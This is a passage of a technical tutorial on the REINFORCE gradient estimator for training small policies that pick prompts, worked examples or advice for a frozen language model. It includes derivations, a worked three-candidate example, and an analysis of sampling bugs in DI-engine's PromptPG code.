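# The REINFORCE gradient estimator with answer rewards from a frozen language model

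## The problem: improving the answers of a model that cannot be changed

REINFORCE is a method for improving a system that makes random choices when the only feedback on a choice is a number, called the reward. It estimates a gradient, which lists how fast the average reward would change if each adjustable number in the system went up a little. A training program then shifts all the adjustable numbers in the direction that raises the average. Williams (1992) introduced the method under that name for neural networks with random units, in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The name abbreviates the update rule, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility", which changes each adjustable number by the product of a step size, the reward minus an offset, and a measure of how that number affected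 the choice.

Researchers now use REINFORCE and closely related methods to improve the answers of large language models that they cannot retrain. A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Many of the strongest run only on their makers' servers, where customers send text in and get text back. Customers still control the text they send, and a second, much smaller model can learn to improve it.

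### The training loop

The large model in this arrangement is the frozen model. The small one is the policy, a probability distribution over possible additions or changes to the frozen model's input. Each addition or change is an action. Given a question, the policy assigns every action a probability and then draws one, much as one rolls a loaded die. Its parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers that fix the loading. One round of training goes like this:

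1. A question $x$ arrives from a training set for which the correct answers, or some other way of grading, already exist.
2. The policy draws an action $a$.
3. The frozen model receives the question and the action together and produces an answer $y$. One such call is a query.
4. A checker grades the answer and returns a reward $r$, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.
5. The training program adjusts $\theta$ so that actions which led to correct answers become more probable.

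The frozen model never changes, so the training itself takes little compute, although the queries in step 3 still cost money. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026) envision a policy of 2 to 10 billion parameters steering a model of a trillion, with gradients computed only for the policy.

### What the policy can choose

An action can be almost anything that fits into the input. For example, the policy might choose two worked examples from a pool of 20 solved arithmetic problems and place them before the new problem, so that the frozen model has a pattern to follow.

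The policy might instead choose prompt tokens, which are the words or word fragments that a language model handles as single units. In *Black-Box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models*, Diao, Huang and colleagues (2022) put a short string of tokens in front of every input and learned a separate probability distribution for each position in the string. These distributions don't depend on the individual question, so the policy learns which tokens suit the task as a whole.

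A policy can also reword the question. In *Ask the Right Questions*, Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017) trained a network to rewrite clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* before a separate system answered them. The clues are convoluted on purpose (one describes Doctor Strange as a "sorcerer & onetime surgeon" for whom travel is no issue), so they could be worded better. The rewrites that worked were not much like the paraphrases a person would write.

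The least constrained kind of action is free-form advice. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write a comment on each question, and these comments raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on a set of tax calculations from 67.2% to 85.6%.

Williams did not have language models in mind when he introduced REINFORCE in 1992. In 2017, Buck and colleagues chose to treat their answerer as a black box, although it was a reading-comprehension network they had trained themselves and then stopped updating. Diao and colleagues, who used GPT-3 in 2022, had no access to the model's internals. By 2025 and 2026, researchers were steering frontier models behind paid interfaces, and the policies had become language models too. In the newest example, *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model whose prompts beat those of the frontier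 models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on two of three benchmarks. The 2026 systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a descendant of REINFORCE that compares several samples drawn for the same input, so their results are good evidence that the loop works but weaker evidence about plain REINFORCE.

### Why backpropagation stops at the frozen model

The usual way to train a neural network is backpropagation. It starts from the error in the output and applies the chain rule backwards through every operation in the network to compute the slope of the error with respect to each parameter. REINFORCE would be unnecessary here if backpropagation could trace the error in an answer back through the frozen model and the added text to the policy.

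The most obvious obstacle is that commercial models are available through an application programming interface (API), a service that accepts inputs and returns outputs without exposing the model itself. Sayana and colleagues note that outside developers cannot see such a model's internal states, gradients or embeddings (the vectors that represent words inside it). This rules out even fine-tuning methods that train only a few small added matrices, because they must run backpropagation through the whole model. Developers still pay for calls to such models. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list Claude Fable 5.2, launched on November 9, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

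Access to the model's weights would not solve the problem, because the action is text. Backpropagation relies on small changes having small effects, and no word is one per cent of the way from "add" to "subtract". Researchers with full access to a model can avoid this by training vectors in place of words, but Diao and colleagues note that commercial prediction APIs accept only discrete tokens.

A right-or-wrong reward also gives backpropagation no useful gradient, even when the model's weights can be downloaded. A slight change in the frozen model's output probabilities usually leaves its answer the same, so the reward stays at 0 or 1. When the answer does change, the reward jumps. The reward's slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

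Buck and colleagues acknowledge that going without these gradients loses information and that the remaining feedback on a rewritten question is noisy. A single reward of 0 could result from a bad action, a question that was too hard, or an unlucky draw from the frozen model.

### The objective

Since individual rewards are so erratic, the quantity worth improving is their average. An expectation, written $\mathbb{E}$, is an average in which each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. The objective is the expected reward:

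$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim M(\cdot \mid x, a)}\big[\,r(x, y)\,\big]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of questions, $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ is the policy's distribution over actions for question $x$, and $M(\cdot \mid x, a)$ is the frozen model's distribution over answers given $x$ and $a$. With rewards of 0 and 1, $J$ is the long-run share of correct answers.

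The three averages correspond to the three sources of randomness Williams identified in 1992: the input from the environment, the learner's choice of output, and the reward for that input and output. Singhal and colleagues write the accuracy of one fixed prompt as an average over questions and sampled answers. Averaging that accuracy over prompts drawn from a policy gives an objective of the same form as $J$.

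$J$ needs the innermost average because the same question with the same action can earn a 1 on one call to the frozen model and a 0 on the next. A deterministic model would make this average unnecessary, and callers have traditionally tried to get one by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero. That option is disappearing. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature setting and two related ones.

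A shorter form of the objective helps with everything that follows. Let $q(x, a)$ be the probability that the frozen model answers question $x$ correctly when it receives action $a$. Then

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\, q(x, a)\Big].$$

The parameters $\theta$ appear only in $\pi_\theta$, the only part of the system that the experimenter controls. The frozen model is described entirely by $q$, which does not depend on $\theta$.

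Williams assumes that the environment is stationary, meaning that the distributions of questions and of rewards stay the same over time. If a provider replaces the model behind an API halfway through training, $q$ and $J$ both change, and the policy's early updates will have optimized the old $J$.

### A running example with three candidates

Suppose there are three candidate worked examples for a question, A, B and C, and the input has room for only one. The frozen model answers correctly with probability 0.9 when A is placed before the question, 0.6 with B, and 0.3 with C. The policy initially chooses each example with probability 1/3.

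| Candidate | Chance of a correct answer, $q$ | Starting probability, $\pi_\theta$ | Contribution to $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 1/3 | 0.1 |

The contributions add up to $J = 0.6$. No policy can do better than 0.9, which it would reach by always choosing A.

To train the policy we need parameters that can move freely while the probabilities stay positive and keep adding up to 1. The softmax function does this. Give each candidate a number, $\theta_A$, $\theta_B$ and $\theta_C$, and set

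$$\pi_\theta(A) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B} + e^{\theta_C}},$$

with the same pattern for B and C. Three zeros give the uniform policy. Raising $\theta_A$ to 0.1 lifts A's probability from 0.333 to about 0.356, takes a little from each of the others, and moves $J$ from 0.600 to about 0.610. The slope for $\theta_A$ is thus about 0.1. Raising $\theta_C$ by the same amount lowers $J$ to about 0.590, a slope of about −0.1. Raising $\theta_B$ does nothing, since B is exactly as good as the current average.

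Gradient ascent takes these slopes and steps uphill:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \nabla_\theta J(\theta),$$

where $\nabla_\theta J$ is the gradient and $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. With $\alpha = 1$ the first step takes the parameters from (0, 0, 0) to (0.1, 0, −0.1), and $J$ rises to about 0.62. Repeating the step many times drives the policy towards A.

### Why $J$ has no closed form

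That calculation was easy only because the example included the numbers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. In practice, we have no formula for the chance that GPT-5.2 completes a tax return correctly after reading a particular piece of advice. We can learn about that chance only by sending the query and checking the answer.

Measuring every $q(x, a)$ separately would take many queries. With 20 candidate examples and two slots, where order matters and no example appears twice, there are $20 \times 19 = 380$ ordered pairs for each question. A computer can easily add up 380 terms, but it must first query the model to estimate each one. A hundred queries per pair would give each estimate a standard error of at most five percentage points, for a total of 38,000 queries per question.

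The sum is far harder to compute for text. Diao and colleagues restrict each position in their prompt to between 50 and 200 candidate tokens, because larger vocabularies made training unstable. Even so, ten positions with 100 candidates each would allow $10^{20}$ different strings. Buck and colleagues' rewriter composes questions from about 16,000 word pieces, which makes roughly $10^{42}$ sequences of length ten, so the sum has too many terms to write out, let alone measure.

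This problem is old and not specific to language models. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys the problem of finding the gradient of an expectation, including when the function inside the expectation is a black box and we can observe only its output. The problem arises in option pricing and queueing theory as well as in reinforcement learning. Researchers usually estimate the gradient from random samples.

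Estimates can go wrong in two ways, and the running example shows both. Suppose an experimenter who does not know the three probabilities draws one candidate from the uniform policy, sends one query and writes down the reward as an estimate of $J$. The result is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. It is never 0.6. Over many repetitions, however, it averages 0.6, and that is what it means for an estimate to be unbiased. Its variance, the average squared distance from its own mean, is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, and averaging ten independent tries cuts this to 0.024. (For a gradient, which has many components, the variance here means the sum over all of them.)

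Mohamed and colleagues want gradient estimates to be unbiased, which lets them guarantee that the optimisation converges, and to have low variance, which permits longer steps and so potentially fewer of them. An estimate can have low variance and still be biased. If an experimenter always sends candidate A, the estimate has a variance of only 0.09, well below 0.24, but averages 0.9 when the true value is 0.6, and more queries with A will not correct this.

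## The REINFORCE estimator and the conditions under which it is unbiased

The reward from a single query is an unbiased estimate of $J$, but training needs the gradient of $J$, which no query returns. REINFORCE estimates this gradient by multiplying the reward by a vector computed from the policy alone. A single product is usually far from the true gradient, but its expected value equals the true gradient if the training program meets a few conditions, which are easy to break without noticing.

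### Deriving the estimator

Take a single question $x$ and write $J_x$ for the expected reward on it. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and $q(x,a)$ does not contain $\theta$, so

$$\nabla_\theta J_x = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\, q(x,a) = \sum_a q(x,a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid x).$$

This is true but doesn't lend itself to sampling, because $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ is not a probability. It can be negative, and over all actions it adds up to zero. A fact about logarithms helps here. By the chain rule, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$, and therefore

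$$\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid x) = \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x).$$

Substituting this puts a probability back in front of every term, which makes the sum an average over actions drawn from the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta J_x = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\, q(x,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, q(x,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x) \,\big].$$

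The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$, called the score, points in the direction that makes action $a$ more probable. It equals $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid x) / \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$, so rare actions tend to have larger scores than common ones, which makes up for how seldom the policy draws them.

The formula still contains $q(x,a)$, which nobody knows. But $q(x,a)$ is itself an average, namely the average reward over the frozen model's possible answers. The score does not depend on the answer, so it can move inside that average. Averaging over questions as well gives

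$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim M(\cdot \mid x,a)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x) \,\big].$$

One question, one action and one query therefore yield an unbiased estimate of the gradient:

$$\hat g = r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x).$$

The frozen model's distribution $M$ appears only as something to draw from. Another way to see why it needs no differentiating is to write down the log-probability of everything that happens in one round:

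$$\log p_\theta(x,a,y) = \log D(x) + \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x) + \log M(y \mid x,a).$$

Only the middle term contains $\theta$, so the gradients of the other two are zero. Lambert's textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the same cancellation for actions that consist of many steps. If the policy writes advice token by token, the score of the whole text is the sum of the scores of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

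Tedrake (2024) writes in the robot control course notes *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation* that this result "should surprise you", because it requires no gradient of the system under control or of its cost. An experimenter could instead train a differentiable imitation of the frozen model and backpropagate through it, but Tedrake points out that the gradients of even a slightly wrong model might be biased.

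The estimator takes about one line of code. The program computes the loss $-r \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$, treats $r$ as a constant, and backpropagates through the policy. Minimising this loss raises the probability of actions that received a reward.

Williams called the score the "characteristic eligibility". He proved in 1992 that if all parameters share one step size, the average REINFORCE update equals that step size times the gradient. Researchers who simulated queues and other random systems were already using the underlying identity, which they called the likelihood-ratio method, to estimate how sensitive a simulated average was to a parameter. Martin Reiman and Alan Weiss described the method in *Sensitivity Analysis for Simulations via Likelihoods* in 1989, and Peter Glynn in *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation for Stochastic Systems* in 1990.

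### The estimator on three candidates

In the running example, the policy chooses A, B or C with probability 1/3 each, and the frozen model then answers correctly with probability 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3, respectively. For a softmax policy, the score's component for candidate $k$ is $1 - \pi_\theta(k)$ if the policy drew $k$, and $-\pi_\theta(k)$ otherwise. Drawing A therefore gives the score (2/3, −1/3, −1/3).

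The same form gives the exact gradient, whose component for candidate $k$ is $\pi_\theta(k)\,(q_k - J)$. This equals $\tfrac13(0.9 - 0.6) = 0.1$ for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C. These values match the slopes measured earlier by nudging each parameter.

A single round can end in six ways:

| Candidate and grade | Probability | Estimate for $(\theta_A, \theta_B, \theta_C)$ |
|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.300 | (0.667, −0.333, −0.333) |
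| A, wrong | 0.033 | (0, 0, 0) |
| B, correct | 0.200 | (−0.333, 0.667, −0.333) |
| B, wrong | 0.133 | (0, 0, 0) |
| C, correct | 0.100 | (−0.333, −0.333, 0.667) |
| C, wrong | 0.233 | (0, 0, 0) |

The average of these estimates is (0.1, 0, −0.1), although no single estimate equals it. The $\theta_A$ component of the average is $0.3 \times 0.667 - 0.2 \times 0.333 - 0.1 \times 0.333 = 0.1$. For $\theta_B$, the terms are −0.1, 0.133 and −0.033, which sum to 0. For $\theta_C$, they are −0.1, −0.067 and 0.067, which sum to −0.1.

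A correct answer after C pushes the policy towards C, even though C is the worst candidate. Averaged over many samples, the updates still move the policy away from C, because A earns its reward three times as often.

### The score averages to zero

Suppose the frozen model answered every question correctly whatever the policy chose. There would be nothing to learn, and the gradient of $J$ would be zero. The estimates would still not be zero, since each would equal the score of whichever action the policy drew. They must therefore cancel on average, and the proof takes one line:

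$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\big] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Probabilities always add up to 1, so whatever probability one action gains, the others lose.

Adding a constant to every reward therefore leaves the average estimate unchanged, so REINFORCE can subtract a baseline to reduce noise, and researchers can code rewards as they like. *RetICL* (Scarlatos and Lan, 2023), which selects worked examples one after another, bases half of its reward on correctness, with 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. This is the usual 0-or-1 reward doubled, minus 1. Doubling the reward doubles the gradient, and subtracting 1 has no effect on average. Individual estimates are still quite different, because wrong answers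 now lower the probability of the chosen actions instead of leaving it unchanged.

The zero mean also provides a way to test a training program. With the reward set to a constant 1, the average of the estimates should approach zero as more actions are drawn. If it doesn't, the estimator is biased. The test needs no queries to the frozen model because the constant reward doesn't depend on its answers.

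### What the training program must get right

The derivation assumed that the program draws actions from the policy with its current parameters. It also assumed that the probability inside the logarithm is the one with which the program really drew the action. Finally, it treated the questions, the frozen model and the grader as independent of $\theta$, except that the policy's choice of action may of course affect the answer. (There is a technical requirement too: the probabilities must be positive and smooth in $\theta$, which a softmax guarantees.)

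The estimator can remain unbiased when the reward depends on more than correctness. The other half of Scarlatos and Lan's reward measures how confident the frozen model was in its own solution, and $\theta$ can affect that confidence only through the choice of examples. If $\theta$ entered the reward directly, for example because the policy network also graded the answers, the true gradient would have an extra term, $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta r]$, which REINFORCE leaves out.

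The estimator remains unbiased for one common reward that depends on $\theta$. As Lambert explains, traditional policy-gradient methods subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta(a \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x))$, where $\beta$ sets its strength. The term that REINFORCE omits, the expected gradient of the reward, is then $-\beta$ times the average of the score $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$, and that average is zero.

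Mistakes in sampling are harder to get away with. Suppose a program draws candidate $k$ with probability $p(k)$ but scores it as if the probability were $\pi_\theta(k)$. With a softmax policy and a constant reward of 1, the average estimate for $\theta_k$ is

$$p(k)\,(1 - \pi_\theta(k)) - (1 - p(k))\,\pi_\theta(k) = p(k) - \pi_\theta(k).$$

When every sample receives the same positive reward, there is nothing to learn, but the update still pulls the policy towards whatever distribution produced the samples. When rewards vary, this pull is added to the learning signal, and a higher average reward makes it stronger.

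### Examples drawn without repetition

Programs that choose several worked examples for a prompt usually prevent repeats, because including the same example twice is rarely useful. The second example is therefore drawn from a pool that no longer contains the first, so $\log \pi_\theta(a_1 \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(a_2 \mid x)$, which assumes two independent draws, is the wrong score for the pair.

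Suppose the policy has learned the probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for A, B and C, and the prompt has room for two examples. A ends up in almost every prompt, with probability 0.978, and B and C in 0.511 of them each. In the faulty score, the component for each candidate is 1 if the prompt contains it and 0 if not, minus twice its probability. On average this comes to

$$(0.978 - 1.6,\; 0.511 - 0.2,\; 0.511 - 0.2) \approx (-0.62,\; 0.31,\; 0.31).$$

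A constant reward should leave the policy unchanged, but one average step with a learning rate of 1 would lower A's probability from 0.8 to about 0.61.

The correct probability of an ordered pair divides by what remained in the pool at the second draw:

$$P_\theta(a_1, a_2 \mid x) = \pi_\theta(a_1 \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a_2 \mid x)}{1 - \pi_\theta(a_1 \mid x)}.$$

For longer selections, the denominator at each draw is 1 minus the total probability of everything already chosen. The denominators contain $\theta$, so they contribute to the score:

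| Order drawn | True probability | Product of the two plain probabilities | Faulty score for $\theta_A$ | Correct score for $\theta_A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A then B, or A then C | 0.400 each | 0.080 each | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| B then A, or C then A | 0.089 each | 0.080 each | −0.60 | −0.69 |
| B then C, or C then B | 0.011 each | 0.010 each | −1.60 | −1.69 |

The true probabilities sum to 1, but the plain products sum to only 0.34. That total changes with $\theta$, so the proof that the score averages to zero no longer applies. Most of the error comes from the top row, where the policy draws A first. A cannot be drawn again, but the faulty score still lowers A's probability because A is absent from the second draw.

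The bias can easily be larger than the true gradient. Suppose the frozen model is right with probability 0.9 when the prompt contains A and 0.3 when it doesn't. The policy should then put even more weight on A, and the true gradient for $\theta_A$ is about 0.023. The faulty estimates average −0.54. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline corrects the sign, but the result is 0.013, a little over half the true value.

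The constant-reward test does not detect the faulty score when the policy is uniform, because every candidate then appears equally often. The drift begins only once the policy gives some examples higher probability than others, and it pushes the policy back towards uniformity. In a training log, this would look like healthy exploration, or like a task on which the choice of examples hardly matters.

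The mistake appears in the version of PromptPG published in DI-engine, an open-source reinforcement-learning library. *Dynamic Prompt Learning via Policy Gradient for Semi-structured Mathematical Reasoning* (Lu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PromptPG, which trains a small network to choose worked examples for GPT-3. DI-engine's sampling routine, in *Source code for ding.model.wrapper.model_wrappers*, subtracts 100 million from the softmax input of every example already chosen, which prevents repeats. The training routine, *ding.policy.prompt_pg*, then adds up the chosen examples' log-probabilities under the original distribution, without the subtraction. The default is one example per prompt, for which the two distributions are the same, so the bias appears only when a user asks for two or more.

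Lu and colleagues' original program selects two examples from 20, so it would have the same bias if it also samples without replacement and sums plain log-probabilities. Its documentation gives the number of examples but not the sampling rule.

Scarlatos and Lan avoid the problem by setting the softmax input of every chosen example to minus infinity inside the policy. Sampling and scoring then use the same probabilities, and the softmax automatically divides by the remaining probability. Their method, RetICL, beat PromptPG on all three of their test sets. This doesn't show how much the bias hurts performance, because RetICL also takes the examples already chosen into account, uses a different reward and trains with a different algorithm.

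Allowing repeats and keeping the simple sum would also be correct, though a prompt would occasionally contain a duplicate. Diao and colleagues allow repeats in their prompts. The program draws the token for each position independently, so adding the log-probabilities is correct.

Correct scoring can still be noisy when the policy selects many items, and some researchers accept bias to reduce the noise. *Credit-assigned policy gradient in two stage ranking* (2026) studies recommendation systems in which one policy shortlists $K$ items and another picks from the shortlist. The number of possible shortlists grows exponentially with $K$, but each trial reveals the result of only one. The proposed method therefore replaces the probability of the exact shortlist with the probability that an item appears on any shortlist. The resulting gradient is biased but, unlike the faulty sum of log-probabilities,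 it comes with a proof that the method can still learn to select the best item if the second policy ranks items reasonably well.

### Top-k sampling

A language-model policy samples text one token at a time, often from only the $k$ most probable tokens, so that very unlikely ones don't spoil the text. This restriction sets all other probabilities to zero and rescales the remaining ones to sum to 1. If the program records the log-probability before this cut but samples the token after it, the score is computed for the original distribution instead of the one the token was drawn from.

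Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $k = 2$. The program draws the first two with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375 and never draws the third. If these draws are scored under the full distribution, a constant reward of 1 produces an average estimate of (0.125, 0.075, −0.2). Every update makes the third token less likely, even though it is never sampled. This mistake sharpens the policy, whereas drawing examples without replacement flattens it. Tokens just below the cutoff become even less likely, so excluding them looks increasingly justified.

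Sampling at a low temperature and scoring at temperature 1 has the same effect. For probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of drawing the first option to 0.97, so a constant reward pushes its parameter up by 0.17 on average.

The simplest remedy is to sample from the full distribution during training. The alternative is to compute the sampled token's log-probability under the truncated distribution, which gives the two remaining tokens in the example probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. This gives an unbiased gradient for the truncated policy as long as the set of the top $k$ tokens stays the same. The third token's parameter then gets no update from these draws, so its probability can change only through changes to the other tokens' parameters.

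### Samples from an older policy

Queries cost money, which is a reason to make more than one update from each batch of answers. But the first update changes the policy, so the stored actions no longer come from the current distribution. Suppose a program drew its actions when the policy was uniform, and the policy has since moved to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). With a constant reward of 1, the old samples produce an average estimate of (−0.47, 0.23, 0.23), which pushes the policy back towards uniform.

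Importance weights correct this. The program multiplies each estimate by the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability when the program drew it:

$$\nabla_\theta J_x = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)}\; q(x,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\right].$$

This works because $\pi_{\text{old}}$ cancels when the average is written out as a sum, leaving the original formula. In the example, the weights are 2.4 for A and 0.3 each for B and C, and the average estimate returns to zero. The correction works only if the old policy could choose every action that the current policy can choose. Top-k sampling can violate this condition, because an action it rules out never appears in the samples and so cannot be reweighted.

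Weights can also become so large that one sample dominates a batch. The weight of a text is the product of the weights of its tokens, so a 100-token piece of advice in which each token has become 5% more probable has a weight of about 130. Lambert describes how Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular successor to REINFORCE, limits this effect by restricting the probability ratio to a range around 1. When a rewarded action is already more probable than the upper limit allows, it no longer contributes to the gradient. This keeps the updates stable, but the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2 and a constant reward of 1 that no baseline offsets, A drops out of the example and the average estimate is (−0.16, 0.08, 0.08). The drag is about a third of what it was without weights.

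A program can train on samples from an older policy even when its author didn't plan to reuse any. The settings in *ding.policy.prompt_pg* describe the algorithm as strictly on-policy, so it should train only on samples from the current policy. But the training routine splits its data into batches of 64 by default and updates the policy after each batch. If more than 64 samples arrive together, all those after the first batch were drawn from an older policy than the one being updated, and the code applies no importance weights. The same file also switches the network to evaluation mode for drawing examples and to training mode for scoring them. If the network uses dropout, which disables random parts of it in training mode only, the two modes assign different probabilities to the same example.

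verl, a newer library for training language models with reinforcement learning, passes separate log-probabilities to its loss functions for the current policy, the old policy and, optionally, the rollout, which is the run that generated the text. The old-policy and rollout log-probabilities can differ even when the parameters are identical, because text-generation software and training software round their arithmetic differently.

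### What unbiasedness does not guarantee

A parameter step can be biased even when the gradient estimate is unbiased. Many programs clip gradients, shortening any estimate whose length exceeds a limit. With the earlier policy (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), one example per prompt and a constant reward of 1, drawing A gives a score of length 0.24, while drawing B or C gives one of length 1.21. Clipping each estimate at 0.5 leaves the score for A unchanged but shrinks the other two by more than half. The average is then no longer zero but (0.094, −0.047, −0.047), which moves the policy towards A, already the most likely answer. *ding.policy.prompt_pg* clips at a length of 5, after averaging over the batch, so its distortion should usually be much smaller.

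Adam, the optimiser in the same program, causes a similar problem. It divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. On the first step the result is just the gradient's sign, so each parameter moves up or down by the full learning rate. In the constant-reward example with a single sample, the average first step is 0.6 learning rates up for A and 0.8 down for B and C, although the true gradient is zero. Larger batches and later steps reduce the effect. Williams's 1992 theorem allows a different step size for each parameter, and the average update still points in a direction that increases expected reward, but only if the step sizes don't depend on the sampled reward or action, as Adam's do. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, has the same drawback.

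The estimate is also unbiased only for the objective that the program actually samples. Both DI-engine and Scarlatos and Lan sample examples at random during training but take the most probable ones at test time. Scarlatos and Lan found that taking the most probable examples worked better than sampling, but the accuracy they report is therefore for a different policy from the one whose expected reward they optimized. *ding.policy.prompt_pg* departs a little further from $J$ by adding a small bonus for randomness, so its updates optimize a combination of expected reward and randomness.

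Following the gradient also does not always lead to the best policy. Tedrake warns that methods of this kind can typically guarantee at best a local optimum, where every small change makes the policy worse. Progress can also be very slow far from any optimum. If the policy in the running example chose C with probability 0.98 and A and B with probability 0.01 each, the gradient for $\theta_A$ would be about 0.006. That is about 17 times smaller than at the start, even though accuracy could now improve by twice as much. The estimator would still be unbiased, but the policy would sample A only once in a hundred draws on average.

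A single estimate can be almost useless even when the estimator is unbiased. At the uniform starting policy, the true gradient (0.1, 0, −0.1) has a length of 0.14. A single estimate is zero 40% of the time, and otherwise has a length of 0.82, nearly six times the true length. One estimate in ten points away from the true gradient and towards C. An accurate estimate therefore takes many samples, which is why Tedrake calls the method clever but "not particularly efficient".

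## From an expectation to a training batch: the Monte Carlo approximation

A single REINFORCE estimate is mostly noise, so training programs average many of them before each update. This is a Monte Carlo approximation, which uses the average of random samples to estimate an expectation that is impractical to compute exactly. The average of $N$ independent estimates has the same mean as one estimate and $1/N$ of its variance. In the running example, a single estimate has a variance of 0.38, while the true gradient has a squared length of 0.02. Reducing the typical error to the size of the gradient therefore takes 19 samples, and reducing it to a tenth of that size takes 1,900.

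The gradient of $J$ is an average over both questions and actions, so a program can draw several actions for one question or move to a new question for each sample. The papers on Active Question Answering and PromptPG, two early systems of this kind, give almost the same formula for an average of $N$ samples, but $N$ counts rewrites of one question in Active Question Answering and different questions in PromptPG.

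### Active Question Answering: many rewrites of one question

Buck and colleagues built Active Question Answering to reword *Jeopardy!* clues for a separate answerer. Its reward is a token-level F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the correct answer is "dirty rotten scoundrels" and the answerer returns "rotten scoundrels", every returned word is right (a precision of 1) but a third of the answer is missing (a recall of 2/3). F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which is 0.8 here. With such a reward, $q(x,a)$ is the average score instead of the chance of a correct answer, and the derivation of the estimator is unchanged.

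For one question $x$, the policy draws several rewrites $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and the answerer returns an answer $y_j$ to each. The gradient estimate is

$$\nabla_\theta J_x \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r(x, y_j)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid x).$$

(The paper writes $N$ for this $n$.) As the policy draws more rewrites, the formula approaches the gradient for that one question only. Buck and colleagues also subtract a baseline, the policy's expected reward on the same question, which they estimate by sampling more rewrites.

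A rewriter that started from random words would almost never earn a reward. Buck and colleagues therefore first trained theirs to translate between the six official languages of the United Nations, then trained it on about 1.5 million pairs of similar English questions. They then switched to REINFORCE for 100,000 steps with a batch size of 64. At one query per item, that is 6.4 million queries, not counting any extra ones for the baseline. Waiting for the answerer took up most of the training time.

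The F1 scores on the test set, in per cent, separate the effect of REINFORCE from the effect of asking many times:

| What the answerer receives | Rewriter before REINFORCE | Rewriter after REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite | 31.0 | 36.8 |
| 20 rewrites, with another network choosing the best answer | 42.9 | 45.6 |

The original clues scored 34.6. A single rewrite from the pretrained network scored lower than the original clues, but after training with REINFORCE, a single rewrite scored 2.2 points higher than them. The full system gained 11.0 points (11.4 in the paper's text), but 8.3 of those could be gained without any reinforcement learning, by making 20 attempts and choosing well among them.

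Chen, Yu and Wang (2021), in *Exploring Fluent Query Reformulations with Text-to-Text Transformers and Reinforcement Learning*, later trained the same pretrained rewriter again. Their formula takes one rewrite for each question in the batch and uses the batch's mean reward as the baseline. They describe this as similar to the original, but it is a different kind of average, and PromptPG uses it too.

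### PromptPG: one selection for each of many questions

PromptPG chooses worked examples for GPT-3, which then solves school mathematics problems about tables, such as the cost of several kinds of beads at different prices per kilogram. *Dynamic Prompt Learning via Policy Gradient for Semi-structured Mathematical Reasoning* defines $N$ as the size of a batch of training problems. The policy makes one selection for each:

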